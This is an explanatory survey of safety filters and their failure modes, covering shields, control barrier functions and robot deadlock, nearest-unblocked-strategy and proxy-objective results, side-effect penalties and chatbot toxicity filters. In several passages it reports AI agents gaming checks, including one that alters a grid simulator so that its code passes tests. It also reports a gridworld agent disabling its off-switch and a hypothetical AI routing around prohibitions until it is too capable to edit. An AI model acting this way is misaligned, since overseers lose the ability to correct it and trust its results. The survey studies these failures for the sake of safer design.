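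The paper's own method learns only from the actions the robots actually carried out. It also trains the agent to copy the filter's response in artificial near-collisions, which avoids the risk of staging real ones. When each robot detected only its surroundings, the trained agents had no collisions in 1,800 simulated test episodes without a filter. Versions that received information about the whole scene did worse in the hardest setting, with collisions in 7 to 8% of episodes.

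There is good evidence that agents can come to rely on a shield, but only weak evidence that training with one leaves them more dangerous than training without one. Almost all of this evidence comes from games and simulations. Designers who expect to remove a shield should at least test the agent without it and compare the result with an agent that never had one.

### When the model is wrong

A shield's guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as its model allows. Suppose the water tank's inlet can deliver 3 litres a second, but the model assumes at most 2. The shield lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank may have received 9 litres and overflowed. After the environment does something the model rules out, the classical shield may permit every action, because Alshiekh and colleagues designed it to work only where the model holds.

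That overflow would be uncovered risk if the agent would have opened the valve even without the shield. A faulty level sensor could cause induced risk. If it reported that a full tank was almost empty, the shield would force the valve open against the agent's choice, and this fallback action would cause the harm.

Carr and colleagues prove which errors in its model a zero-risk shield can tolerate. If the shield only has to avoid bad states, the model must include every event that can happen, but it may also include events that never happen, and its probabilities may all be wrong. If the shield must also ensure that the agent can still reach its goal, the model must include exactly the events that can happen, although the probabilities can still be wrong.

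Allowing a little risk can make an agent more useful, but the shield then needs a much more accurate model because it has to add up probabilities. Heck and colleagues assume that the designer knows all of these probabilities. If each of 100 independent steps carries a 2% risk instead of the expected 1%, the chance of at least one failure rises from 63% to 87%.

Even with a correct model, a shield can also miss dangers that lie too far ahead. The shield in the Snake experiments checked only a limited number of steps ahead, because computation time grows exponentially with that number. Könighofer and colleagues warn that an agent may reach a position from which every available action is dangerous. This would be uncovered risk if the agent would have reached that position without the shield, and induced risk if the shield had blocked a slightly risky route that would have ended safely.

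None of these shield experiments measured how often that happens, but *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) does so for a related filter on simulated robots. The filter tested the robot's planned actions in an exact copy of the simulator, so its model had no errors. It still made some safe episodes unsafe, but it made far more unsafe episodes safe. In one set of 210 episodes, each run with and without the filter, it made 55 unsafe episodes safe and 1 safe episode unsafe. Across eight combinations of robot software and test tasks, it raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points and made at most 7 safe episodes unsafe in each.

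## Filters that keep a robot out of forbidden states

A shield picks from a limited set of actions, but a robot's motors accept a continuous range of commands. A safety filter can therefore correct a command slightly instead of blocking it. Many filters do this with a control barrier function, a formula that gives each state a number showing whether the state is permitted and how much room is left before the limit.

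### How a barrier function works

The function, h, is zero or positive in permitted states and negative in forbidden ones. Suppose a point robot must stay out of a disc of radius 1 m centred at the origin. A suitable h is x² + y² − 1, which is 8 when the robot is 3 m from the centre, zero on the edge and negative inside.

The filter limits how fast h may fall. In the simplest version, the condition is

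rate of change of h ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Far from the disc, h is large and may fall quickly. On the edge, it may not fall at all. A robot that starts in a permitted state and always meets the condition therefore never enters a forbidden one.

The filter solves a small optimisation problem many times a second to find the command that meets the condition and differs least from the original. If the original already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

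Suppose the robot approaches the disc from the left along the x-axis, heading for (3, 0) on the far side. Its controller commands a speed in metres per second equal to the distance to that point in metres, and γ is 1 per second.

| Position | h | Commanded speed | Speed after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 0) | 8 | 6 m/s | 1.33 m/s |
| (−2, 0) | 3 | 5 m/s | 0.75 m/s |
| (−1.1, 0) | 0.21 | 4.1 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
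| (−1, 0) | 0 | 4 m/s | 0 m/s |

At (−1, 0), any movement to the right would take the robot into the disc. It could move sideways, but that would differ more from the original command than standing still would, so the filter cancels the whole command. Because the robot hasn't moved, the filter computes the same result at every later step, and the robot stays there permanently.

Without the filter, the robot would have driven into the disc, so stopping is an improvement. But the filter checks only that the robot stays out of the disc, so a robot that never reaches its destination still passes.

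### When a nudge frees the robot

Control engineers call such a stuck point an undesired equilibrium. The one at (−1, 0) is unstable. If something pushes the robot 1 cm along the edge, the original command no longer points straight at the centre of the disc. The filter removes only the part that points inwards, and the rest carries the robot further round the edge. About two seconds later, the robot leaves the edge and drives to its goal.

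*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result for systems that move in a plane with one bounded obstacle. Under some technical conditions, the unstable stuck points outnumber the stable ones by exactly one, so the total is odd and there is always at least one unstable stuck point. Choosing a different h for the same obstacle doesn't remove any of the stuck points.

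Nudging a robot away from a stable stuck point doesn't help, because the robot returns to it. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) gives a simulated example, with a forbidden disc of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3) and the goal at the origin. The controller pulled the robot towards the goal six times as strongly horizontally as vertically.

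A robot that comes down from above gets stuck at the top of this disc. If something pushes it to the right, the strong horizontal pull brings it back before it can slide off. It would have to get about 66° round the edge to escape. In the simulation, even a robot that started at (4, 4), well away from the disc, never reached the goal.

Under the test that Reis and colleagues derive, the stuck point is stable if the contour line of the function that pulls the robot to its goal bends more sharply there than the edge of the obstacle. For this disc, that happens when the horizontal pull is more than three times the vertical one. With equal pulls, the top of the disc would be an unstable stuck point like the one at (−1, 0).

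The example also fits the count by Mestres and colleagues, since it has one stable stuck point at the top and two unstable ones, 66° to either side. They also describe an obstacle with a hollow in its outline that creates stable stuck points for any controller that would reach the goal without the filter. In three dimensions, a filtered system can also circle a spherical obstacle forever.

### Robots that block each other

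When several robots share a space, each pair can have its own barrier function, such as the squared distance between them minus a squared safety margin. Each robot takes half the responsibility for keeping this value from falling too fast. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) proves that this rule can stop every robot short of its goal.

In the simplest case, two robots approach each other head-on, each with its goal beyond the other. Both drive freely at first. Then the filter slows one, and later the other, until they are exactly one safety margin apart and stay there. Every command lies along the line between them, so neither robot moves aside. Making one robot more aggressive than the other doesn't help. Three identical robots also stall if they start at the corners of an equilateral triangle and each heads straight across it.

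Deadlock also occurs outside simulations. When Grover and colleagues ran the filter on three small Khepera robots, the robots stalled until someone intervened by hand. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) reports deadlock with every barrier-function method tested in a long experiment with several vehicles. These trials don't give a rate of deadlock for ordinary work, where exact symmetry should be rarer.

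Small disturbances can end some of these deadlocks, but Grover and colleagues warn that the robots may fall back into them. *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard, 2026) reports that earlier research showed that deadlocks were unstable only for small groups whose controllers had central information or chose the robots' actions jointly. When each robot reacts only to what it senses nearby, the deadlocks remain stable.

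### When no permitted command exists

The robots described so far could change speed instantly, but real motors and brakes have limits. *Learning Feasibility Constraints for Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives the example of a robot that approaches an obstacle too fast to brake in time. At 3 m/s, a robot that can brake at 2 m/s² needs 2.25 m to stop. If the obstacle is 2 m ahead, no command the brakes can carry out will prevent a collision, and the optimisation has no solution.

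*Feasibility Guaranteed Traffic Merging Control Using Control Barrier Functions* (2022) describes a simulation of merging traffic in which vehicles could brake at up to 2 m/s² and accelerate at up to 3 m/s². After 85 seconds, the filter on one vehicle had no permitted command left. The researchers set the vehicle to full braking so that the simulation could continue, but the proof of safety no longer applied.

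One fix is to include the braking distance in h, so that a fast robot has to start slowing down earlier. *Feasibility-Guided Learning for Robust Control in Constrained Optimal Control Problems* (2019) notes that engineers had already done this for adaptive cruise control. The RSS following distance works in a similar way. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) recommends that before adjusting a filter that has no allowed commands left, engineers check whether the machine could stay in the permitted set at all.

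Two safety conditions can also conflict. For the drone in *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), this can happen only when the obstacle lies exactly in line with the drone's thrust. The drone can leave such a position at once, but until it does, the filter has to relax one condition.

Good design can make these failures rare. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) builds the motor limits into the filter, and the filter found a solution at all 74,590 control steps of a racing evaluation. This result concerns the motor limits, while protection from collisions is only approximate because h is learned from data.

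### Ways out and what they cost

The simplest remedy for a stuck robot is a small disturbance to its command, but the disturbed command must also pass through the filter. In *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*, Reis and Aguiar (2024) criticise an earlier method that disturbs the safety condition instead. If the robot is stuck on the edge of the permitted set, this method can let it cross into the forbidden set. This is a serious problem because Mestres and colleagues prove that the stuck points of a pure safety filter always lie on that edge.

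*Reachability Barrier Networks* avoids this problem by having the software command two vehicles to turn away from each other for 100 time steps when they keep similar headings for too long. The filter still checks those commands as usual, but the vehicles take a longer route.

Reis and colleagues remove the stuck points on the edge by rotating the direction of the strong pull as the robot nears the obstacle. With this change, robots that had got stuck in their simulations reached the goal. The proof applies only to robots that can move directly in any direction, which rules out an ordinary car.

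Engineers can set right-of-way rules for groups of robots. *LiveNet* (2024) lists rules under which robots pass each other clockwise, reserve a crossing, bid for it in an auction or let a language model decide. According to *LiveNet*, such rules disturb the robots' paths more than necessary and often fail when others don't cooperate. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) instead measures how symmetrical an encounter is and slightly changes a robot's speed before a deadlock can form.

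Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, include preferences in the optimisation about which robot yields. They prove that the robots can't all stop permanently before the crossing if one has preference over all the others and each robot's own controller tells it to set off from rest. In simulations, two robots started 30 m from a crossing and aimed for 3 m/s. The preferred robot went first, and reversing the preference reversed the order. When the preferred robot broke down 10 m before the crossing, the other went ahead. Each calculation took 1.4 milliseconds on average.

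This method needs a central computer that receives every robot's position and speed. It also needs a lot of space. The optimisation may miss the safety condition by a limited amount, partly because of the limits of the brakes, so tuning the penalty cannot fully remove the shortfall. Rostomyan and colleagues compensate with a wider margin, and they also assume that a robot brakes at only 30% of its full strength. With their settings, the zone that only one robot may occupy extends about 8.4 m from the crossing point at full speed, although each robot has a radius of 1 m. A stronger preference for yielding also makes the second robot cross later.

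The method from Sinhmar and colleagues uses no central computer or communication. Each robot stays on its path and speeds up or slows down according to which robot seems likely to arrive first. As a conflict becomes urgent, the robots respond more strongly to small differences in arrival time, so a tie can't last. The researchers prove that every conflict clears in finite time without a collision, provided that all the robots use the method and can sense each other early enough. The proof excludes head-on meetings, where a robot has to plan a new path, so it doesn't cover the simplest deadlock that Grover and colleagues describe.

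### When standing still is dangerous

A warehouse robot that stops in an empty corner only loses time, but if it stops in an aisle that others need, it blocks them, as driverless cars do when they stop in traffic. A drone that hovers in front of an obstacle drains its battery and will eventually land or fall.

A stuck robot may also have little room for error. Reis and Aguiar point out that stable stuck points can be arbitrarily close to unsafe states, so designers must use very cautious margins. A robot with a generous margin can wait quite safely at the edge of its permitted set, but without that margin, a gust of wind or a small measurement error could cause the collision that the filter was supposed to prevent.

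The danger can also come from what the robot is holding. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter when a child walks towards its path. The robot plans its tasks with a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and adaptable to many uses.

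A filter that checks only for collisions might let a robot carrying a hot pan pass 0.3 m from a child. The burn risk is uncovered, because the filter has no information about heat and the robot would have come at least as close without the filter. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan, and the robot would stop while still holding the pan. If the child then ran into the pan, and the robot would otherwise have put it on the counter by then, the rule would have induced the burn.

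Kim and colleagues propose a modular guardrail, a set of separate safety components that the robot's main model can't bypass. One layer monitors the robot's perception, plans and commands for signs of danger. A "decision gate" then approves or rejects whole plans, and an "action gate" corrects individual movements, much as a barrier function does.

In the kitchen, the monitoring layer would respond to the risk of a burn by enlarging the forbidden zone around the child. The action gate would increase the clearance from 0.3 m to 1.0 m, slow the robot down and have it put the pan down farther away. The decision gate would let the robot continue as long as the action gate could keep that distance. Otherwise, it would reject the plan or ask a person.

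A child moving at 1 m/s would cover 0.3 m in 0.3 seconds and 1.0 m in one second, so the wider zone gives the robot much more time to react. But the example is a thought experiment, and Kim and colleagues report no trial of it. The wider zone could also bring back the earlier problems. If the child is already 0.6 m away when the limit changes to 1.0 m, the robot is now in a forbidden state and has to back away. If a wall is behind it, the robot may have no permitted command, and rejecting the plan could leave it standing there holding the pan.

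A more basic objection is that a filter can act on a hazard only after someone or something has named it. Kim and colleagues themselves criticise action-level filters for relying on unsafe sets defined in advance, and they consider a complete specification impossible in an open-ended environment. Their monitoring layer partly answers this objection because it can use a language model to recognise dangers that no engineer listed. But they concede that this model may share training data with the model it checks, so both may miss the same hazard. It may also be too slow, in which case the action gate would have to make cautious adjustments in the meantime.

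After recognising a hazard, the software must also translate it into a limit that the action gate can enforce. For a hot, dry pan, keeping a larger distance from the child may be enough. If the pan is full of hot oil, the robot must also avoid sudden stops, and a filter that brakes hard to keep that distance could spill the oil. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robots that handle objects, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn that making one layer safer doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system.

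## Optimisers under incomplete lists of prohibitions

A car that brakes when the gap ahead is too short has one fixed response, whereas an optimiser scores many possible plans and carries out the one that scores highest. If engineers forbid that plan, the optimiser carries out the highest-scoring plan that remains.

Suppose a program schedules delivery drivers and scores each plan by the number of parcels they deliver per day. A plan in which drivers skip their rest breaks scores 120. One in which they take their breaks but skip the safety checks on their vans scores 119, and a sensible plan scores 100. If a rule forbids skipping breaks, the program switches to the plan with unchecked vans and loses only one point. Both bad plans score well because they save time by making the work less safe, and the rule forbids only one of them.

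### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, by the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that this problem will keep coming back if programmers try to remove an AI's bad behaviour one prohibition at a time. In its main example, an AI with the goal of making people happy starts by telling jokes and helping people take out the rubbish. Then the programmers give it more computing power, so it can consider more plans, and the best one it finds is to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and add a 100-point penalty for giving people heroin.

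The AI's next plan uses cocaine, so the programmers add the other prohibited drugs to the list. The AI then plans to develop a new drug that isn't on the list. When the programmers forbid it to force any drug on people, it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay people to do it, and then to run adverts that persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After the last patch, the AI goes back to helping with the rubbish. Later it finds a way to make people's brains produce their own opiates, and by then it is too capable for the programmers to edit.

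The argument depends on three conditions. First, the system must choose plans by their consequences, or search in some other way that favours plans similar to a blocked one for the same reason it favoured the blocked one. Second, there must be too many similar plans for anyone to check. In noughts and crosses, a designer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square is nearly equivalent, but nobody can check every chemical that might replace a forbidden one. Third, the designers must be unable to define exactly what they want. Chess does not meet this condition because its rules define a win, so chess programs don't need endless patches.

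In this example, the cocaine would be an induced risk, because the AI would not have used it if heroin had been allowed. But the rule also prevents the harm from heroin, so its net effect depends on which drug is worse. The score ranks plans by how well they serve the goal, not by how much damage they do, so it doesn't show which drug is worse.

People sometimes behave this way. When a law bans a profitable practice, businesses often switch to a close variant that is barely legal. Yudkowsky concedes that people obeying the law are a poor analogy for algorithms, and the drug example is a thought experiment. Only tests can show how often today's language-model agents find a substitute after a block.

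In a comment on the article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees that a system built to maximise one thing, with penalties for known bad solutions, looks "totally doomed". He therefore doubts that reasonable designers would build one. Yudkowsky replies that advanced systems will probably end up maximising something over a rich set of options, even if their designers intend otherwise.

Yudkowsky recommends listing permitted strategies instead of forbidden ones, which makes any unforeseen plan off limits by default. That would rule out the new drug, but also any good plan that nobody had thought of.

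### A theorem about unmentioned values

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a related result about goals that omit something people value. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, and utility, the total value to them, rises with each attribute. The attributes share a limited resource, so once it runs out, increasing one attribute means reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum level.

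The designer gives a robot a proxy, a stand-in objective that mentions only some of the attributes and rises with each of them. The robot then changes the world until the proxy is as high as the shared limit allows. The theorem states that utility will end up at or below any level you care to name, however low, under two conditions:

- For every level of utility, the possible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing any attribute far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad.
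- At least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor.

The proof starts with any level of utility. The first condition guarantees that one of the possible states reaching that level has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can slightly lower an unmentioned attribute and use the freed resource to raise a mentioned one. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state that reaches the chosen level, so a robot that fully maximises the proxy must end up below that level.

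Suppose a video site values two attributes, watch time x and its users' well-being y, and total value is x + y. The system's objective includes only watch time. x²/10 + y can't exceed 10, so each extra point of watch time lowers the maximum possible well-being by more than the last.

| Watch time | Highest possible well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
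| 20 | −30 | −10 |
| 30 | −80 | −50 |

Total value rises at first and peaks at 5 points of watch time. But nothing in the objective stops the system there, so it continues until well-being reaches its floor. With a floor of −80, total value ends up at −50, and a lower floor would make it worse.

The harm therefore depends on the assumption about the floor. If well-being could never fall below 5, the system would stop at about 7.1 points of watch time, with a total value of 12.1, which is higher than at the start. The harm also depends on the first condition. If each point of watch time always lowered well-being by half a point, total value would keep rising and the system would do no net harm.

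Engineers might create such a floor with a local safety rule that forbids the system to let well-being fall below 5. This would solve the problem if people valued nothing else, but suppose they also value the diversity of the videos, z, and that x²/10 + y + z can't exceed 20. The site starts with no watch time and 10 points each of well-being and diversity.

If the system maximises watch time without limit, diversity falls to its floor with or without the rule. The rule protects well-being, so the loss of diversity is uncovered risk. But suppose the system has a fixed target of 20 points of watch time, which forces well-being and diversity down to a combined −20. Without the rule, it might lower only well-being, to −30, and leave diversity at 10. With the rule, well-being stays at 5 and diversity has to fall to −25. The rule induces this loss of diversity, and total value is zero in both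 cases.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example has four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, diversity and community well-being. The squares of their values can add up to at most 100. An even split gives each attribute 5 points, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only the first two gives them about 7.1 each and the others nothing, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, utility rose at first and then fell below its starting level, whichever two attributes the system maximised.

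### Objectives that mention everything

The theorem covers only proxies that leave out an attribute entirely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) attributes to Neth the objection that a proxy could include every attribute but combine them more simply than people do. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) examines when maximising a proxy is harmful and argues that the answer creates problems for applying decision theory.

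Cross and colleagues extend the analysis to proxies that include every attribute and find that they can fail too. For any state in which nobody can improve one attribute without making another worse, some proxy that rises with every attribute will lead an optimiser there. For example, a restaurant's purchasing system might value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve as many cheap meals as possible. Including every attribute does at least prevent the system from giving up one without gaining another.

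An optimiser can cause a disaster even if its objective is wrong about only one outcome. Suppose two trains approach a junction where a program controls two switches, which gives four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes the trains crash, at 0. If the program's values match for the first three but it gives the crash a value of 1, it will choose the crash. With 20 switches there would be more than a million settings, and a single error of this kind would still make the program choose a crash.

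These results show that disastrous proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the training process is strict enough.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the stronger claim that a sufficiently capable system with a fixed goal defined by outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. In their example, a software agent maintains the code that runs an electricity grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The grid is then at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

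Designers can usually patch the objective to rule out a failure like this once they have identified it. Marklund and colleagues accept this but think there are far too many possible failures to list in advance. They prove that, under their conditions, a safe objective would have to contain an impractical amount of information about what people want.

Their main proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. That is a very strong assumption, since someone who objects to a blackout in one city probably objects to a blackout in another. They also consider a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value, and argue that this would barely help. But that version still assumes that the value of one group gives no information about the value of another, so the proof probably overstates how much designers would have to specify.

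### Penalties for side effects

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a robot can't do this kind of damage if it keeps every unmentioned attribute constant, because any gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain. This requirement can be very restrictive. In the two-attribute example, any watch time lowers well-being, so the system could do nothing. It is also hard to hold an attribute constant if nobody thought to mention it.

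Side-effect penalties are meant to avoid this problem by replacing the list with one general rule. At each step, the agent receives its task reward minus a penalty, β × d, where d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline and β sets the penalty's weight. A robot that has to cross a room could lose more by breaking a vase than it gains from the shorter route. If its job is to make an omelette, the reward can still outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs.

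Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure the change by what the agent can no longer bring about. Let R(s; x) be how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if x is out of reach, and in between if the journey takes time. The relative reachability penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state b:

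d(s; b) = average over all states x of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Suppose a small world has 100 states, the vase is intact in 40 of them, and travel time doesn't count. Breaking the vase makes those 40 states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.4. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could still return to the baseline, so the penalty was the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

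Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, instead measures how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect to collect on goal i, with later rewards counting for less, if it took action a in state s and pursued that goal from then on. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

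penalty(s, a) = sum over all goals of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / (sum over all goals of Qᵢ(s, ∅))

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two other goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and an action would change them to 6 and 13. The penalty is 4 + 3 = 7. Dividing by 20 gives 0.35, and with λ at 0.67 the agent loses about 0.23 from its task reward. Gains count as well as losses.

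The other goals don't have to resemble what people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that five were enough to make the agent cautious. Their explanation is that an irreversible change, such as breaking expensive equipment, affects the agent's ability to do many different things.

### Undoing the task and stopping other people

Both penalties need a baseline, and a poor one can make the agent cause harm it would not otherwise have caused. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in gridworlds, small simulated rooms in which an agent moves one square at a time. The first is the state of the world when the agent started. The second, inaction, is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The third, stepwise inaction, is the state it would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

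In the box test, an agent that takes the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner and can't get it back out. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box aside. In the sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry diner, and the agent can reach its goal just as fast without touching the dish. In the vase test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls off the end and breaks. The table gives the results for relative reachability when travel time counts.

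| Undesired behaviour | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the box into the corner | Yes | No | No | No |
| Takes the diner's sushi off the belt | Sometimes | Yes | No | No |
| Puts the rescued vase back on the belt | Rarely | No | Yes | No |

The sushi result is an example of interference, in which the agent stops other people from making changes. If the diner eats the dish, the world can never return to its starting state, so the agent is penalised for something it didn't do. It avoids the penalty by taking the food away.

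The vase result is an example of offsetting, in which the agent undoes the benefit of its own task. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent collects its reward for the rescue and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. Stepwise inaction removes this incentive because the agent is penalised for each change only once, when it makes the change.

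Both behaviours are induced risk, and the evidence is unusually clear because the researchers ran the same tests without a penalty. On a scale where 0 is the undesired behaviour and 1 is the best possible result, the agent without a penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi test and 0.98 in the vase test. Adding a penalty with the wrong baseline reduced these scores to 0. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty strengths for each combination and kept the best, so a badly chosen strength probably doesn't explain the failures. In the box test, the penalty raised the score from 0 to nearly 1.

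Whether the agent offsets its actions also depends on details besides the baseline. If travel time doesn't count and the penalty covers only losses, taking the vase off the belt incurs no penalty because the agent can always put it back. The agent then has nothing to offset, so it leaves the vase off the belt even with the inaction baseline.

Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in five similar tests. The agent that used the starting state as its baseline blocked a pallet on its way to a person, and the one that used inaction put the vase back. The agent without a penalty did neither, and the one that used stepwise inaction passed all five tests.

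In one of the five test environments, the agent could disable its own off-switch. The agent without a penalty did so, as did agents penalised only for losses in what they could do. Staying switched on is a gain, so their penalty did not cover it. Penalising gains as well as losses prevented this, at least when the agent could predict delayed effects. But Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalising gains can also discourage changes that people would welcome.

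The researchers designed these toy worlds, which contain only a few objects, to bring out particular faults. The experiments show why a penalty can cause harm, but not how often it would in a factory or a home.

### What doing nothing leaves out

The stepwise inaction baseline also has gaps. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee over the seats changes almost nothing compared with a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better baseline, such as following the road, but admit that this is hard to define for every task.

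Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that offsetting is sometimes what people want. For example, a robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it behind itself, because the wind could knock over a vase inside. With a stepwise inaction baseline, the robot is penalised for the future breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it, so it has no incentive to close it. Lindner and colleagues think a good baseline would let the agent undo things it did only as a means to an end, like opening the door, but not the result of the task itself. They consider the problem unsolved.

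*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) instead rewards the agent for staying able to do other tasks later. To avoid interference, it uses a baseline to filter out changes that would have happened anyway. It proves that this works in worlds without chance events, but assumes that someone has already chosen the baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction as its baseline, for much the same reasons as the earlier papers.

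### Limiting, doubting and updating the objective

One response is to optimise less. The video site in the two-attribute example does best at 5 points of watch time, so a weaker system that got only that far would be better than a stronger one. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that even a proxy with very little information about what people want can improve on the starting point if the system pursues it gently enough, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". The proof shows that a suitable proxy and level of effort exist, but designers still have to find them.

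Cross and colleagues suggest quantilisers, which choose at random from the best-scoring share of their options instead of always taking the top one. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is disastrous and every disastrous plan scores in the top 10%. A maximiser is certain to choose a disastrous plan if one scores highest, while a system that picks evenly from the top 10% has a 1% chance of choosing one. That risk would still build up over many independent choices, as it does with a shield that allows a small risk at each step. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle, because its objective will inevitably differ from what people intended.

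A second response is to make the system uncertain about its objective. Krakovna and colleagues discuss a method that treats the stated reward as evidence of that objective and considers other rewards that would have fitted the training environment equally well. This method helps when the agent meets something new, but not if the stated reward was already wrong in training. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) has the system plan for the worst case.

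In the two-attribute example, worst-case planning works well if the system has the right range of uncertainty about the value of well-being. If the range for one point of well-being runs from zero to one point of watch time, the plan with the best guaranteed gain stops at 5 points of watch time, the true optimum. If the range runs up to ten points, the plan stops at 0.5 and achieves very little. If nobody included well-being among the things that might matter, the uncertainty doesn't help.

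The third response is to update the objective as gaps appear. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates can guarantee improvement, provided the proxy objective always includes the attributes that matter most at the time, the robot doesn't waste resources, and the world changes only slightly between updates. If the robot also leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, and people choose the right pair of attributes to trade off at each step, the process reaches the best possible state. But if the robot may waste resources without limit, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately.

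Marklund and colleagues also favour continual updates, so that designers can respond to what they see and the system can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, automate part of this for language-model agents. They use a penalty like that of Turner and colleagues, strengthening it after each observed failure and relaxing it after safe actions.

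Updating the objective is the most practical of the three responses, since engineers already do this when something goes wrong. But it works only if people notice the harm before it becomes irreversible and can still change the objective. In Yudkowsky's example, the programmers catch every bad plan until the AI becomes too capable for them to edit.

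## Refusal rules and content filters in chatbots

The companies that run chatbots also write lists of prohibited content, such as hate speech, instructions for making weapons and encouragement of self-harm. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. Engineers can apply a prohibition to the text the model learns from, to the user's message or to the model's reply.

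### Where the rules act

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) reviews the main types of guardrail. Developers can remove unwanted documents before training. They can then train the model on people's judgments of sample replies, which teaches it to refuse some kinds of request. Once the chatbot is running, standing instructions steer it, and separate classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) can block a user's message or a reply. Some systems also check the model's use of outside tools.

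Each of these checks covers only a small part of the situation. A data filter screens documents long before anyone uses the chatbot. A filter on the user's message estimates the danger from the question alone, although a pharmacist and someone in despair may ask the same thing about a medicine. A filter on the reply checks what the chatbot is about to send, but not what the person does afterwards.

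Most of these checks also evaluate one message at a time. Ramnauth and colleagues point out that a conversation can do harm even if every reply in it is acceptable. For example, a chatbot instructed to recommend professional help when a user seems at risk may not do so if the signs build up slowly over several messages.

### Filtering out toxic language

Early language models produced insults and slurs because they learned from web text that contained them. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tested several remedies in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They measured toxicity with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be rude or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion.

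One remedy was to delete every training document that scored above a threshold and train a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold left only 22% of the documents. Another was to have the model generate up to four continuations of a prompt and use a second classifier to pick an acceptable one, or the least toxic if none was. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored as toxic.

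| | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44% | 87% |
| Strictest data filter | 17% | 41% |
| Output filter | 5% | 31% |
| Both filters | 1% | 8% |

Human raters agreed that toxicity had fallen. But after strong filtering, most of the continuations that still got very high toxicity scores were false alarms. With the strictest data filter, 30% of the continuations that scored as toxic contained the word "gay".

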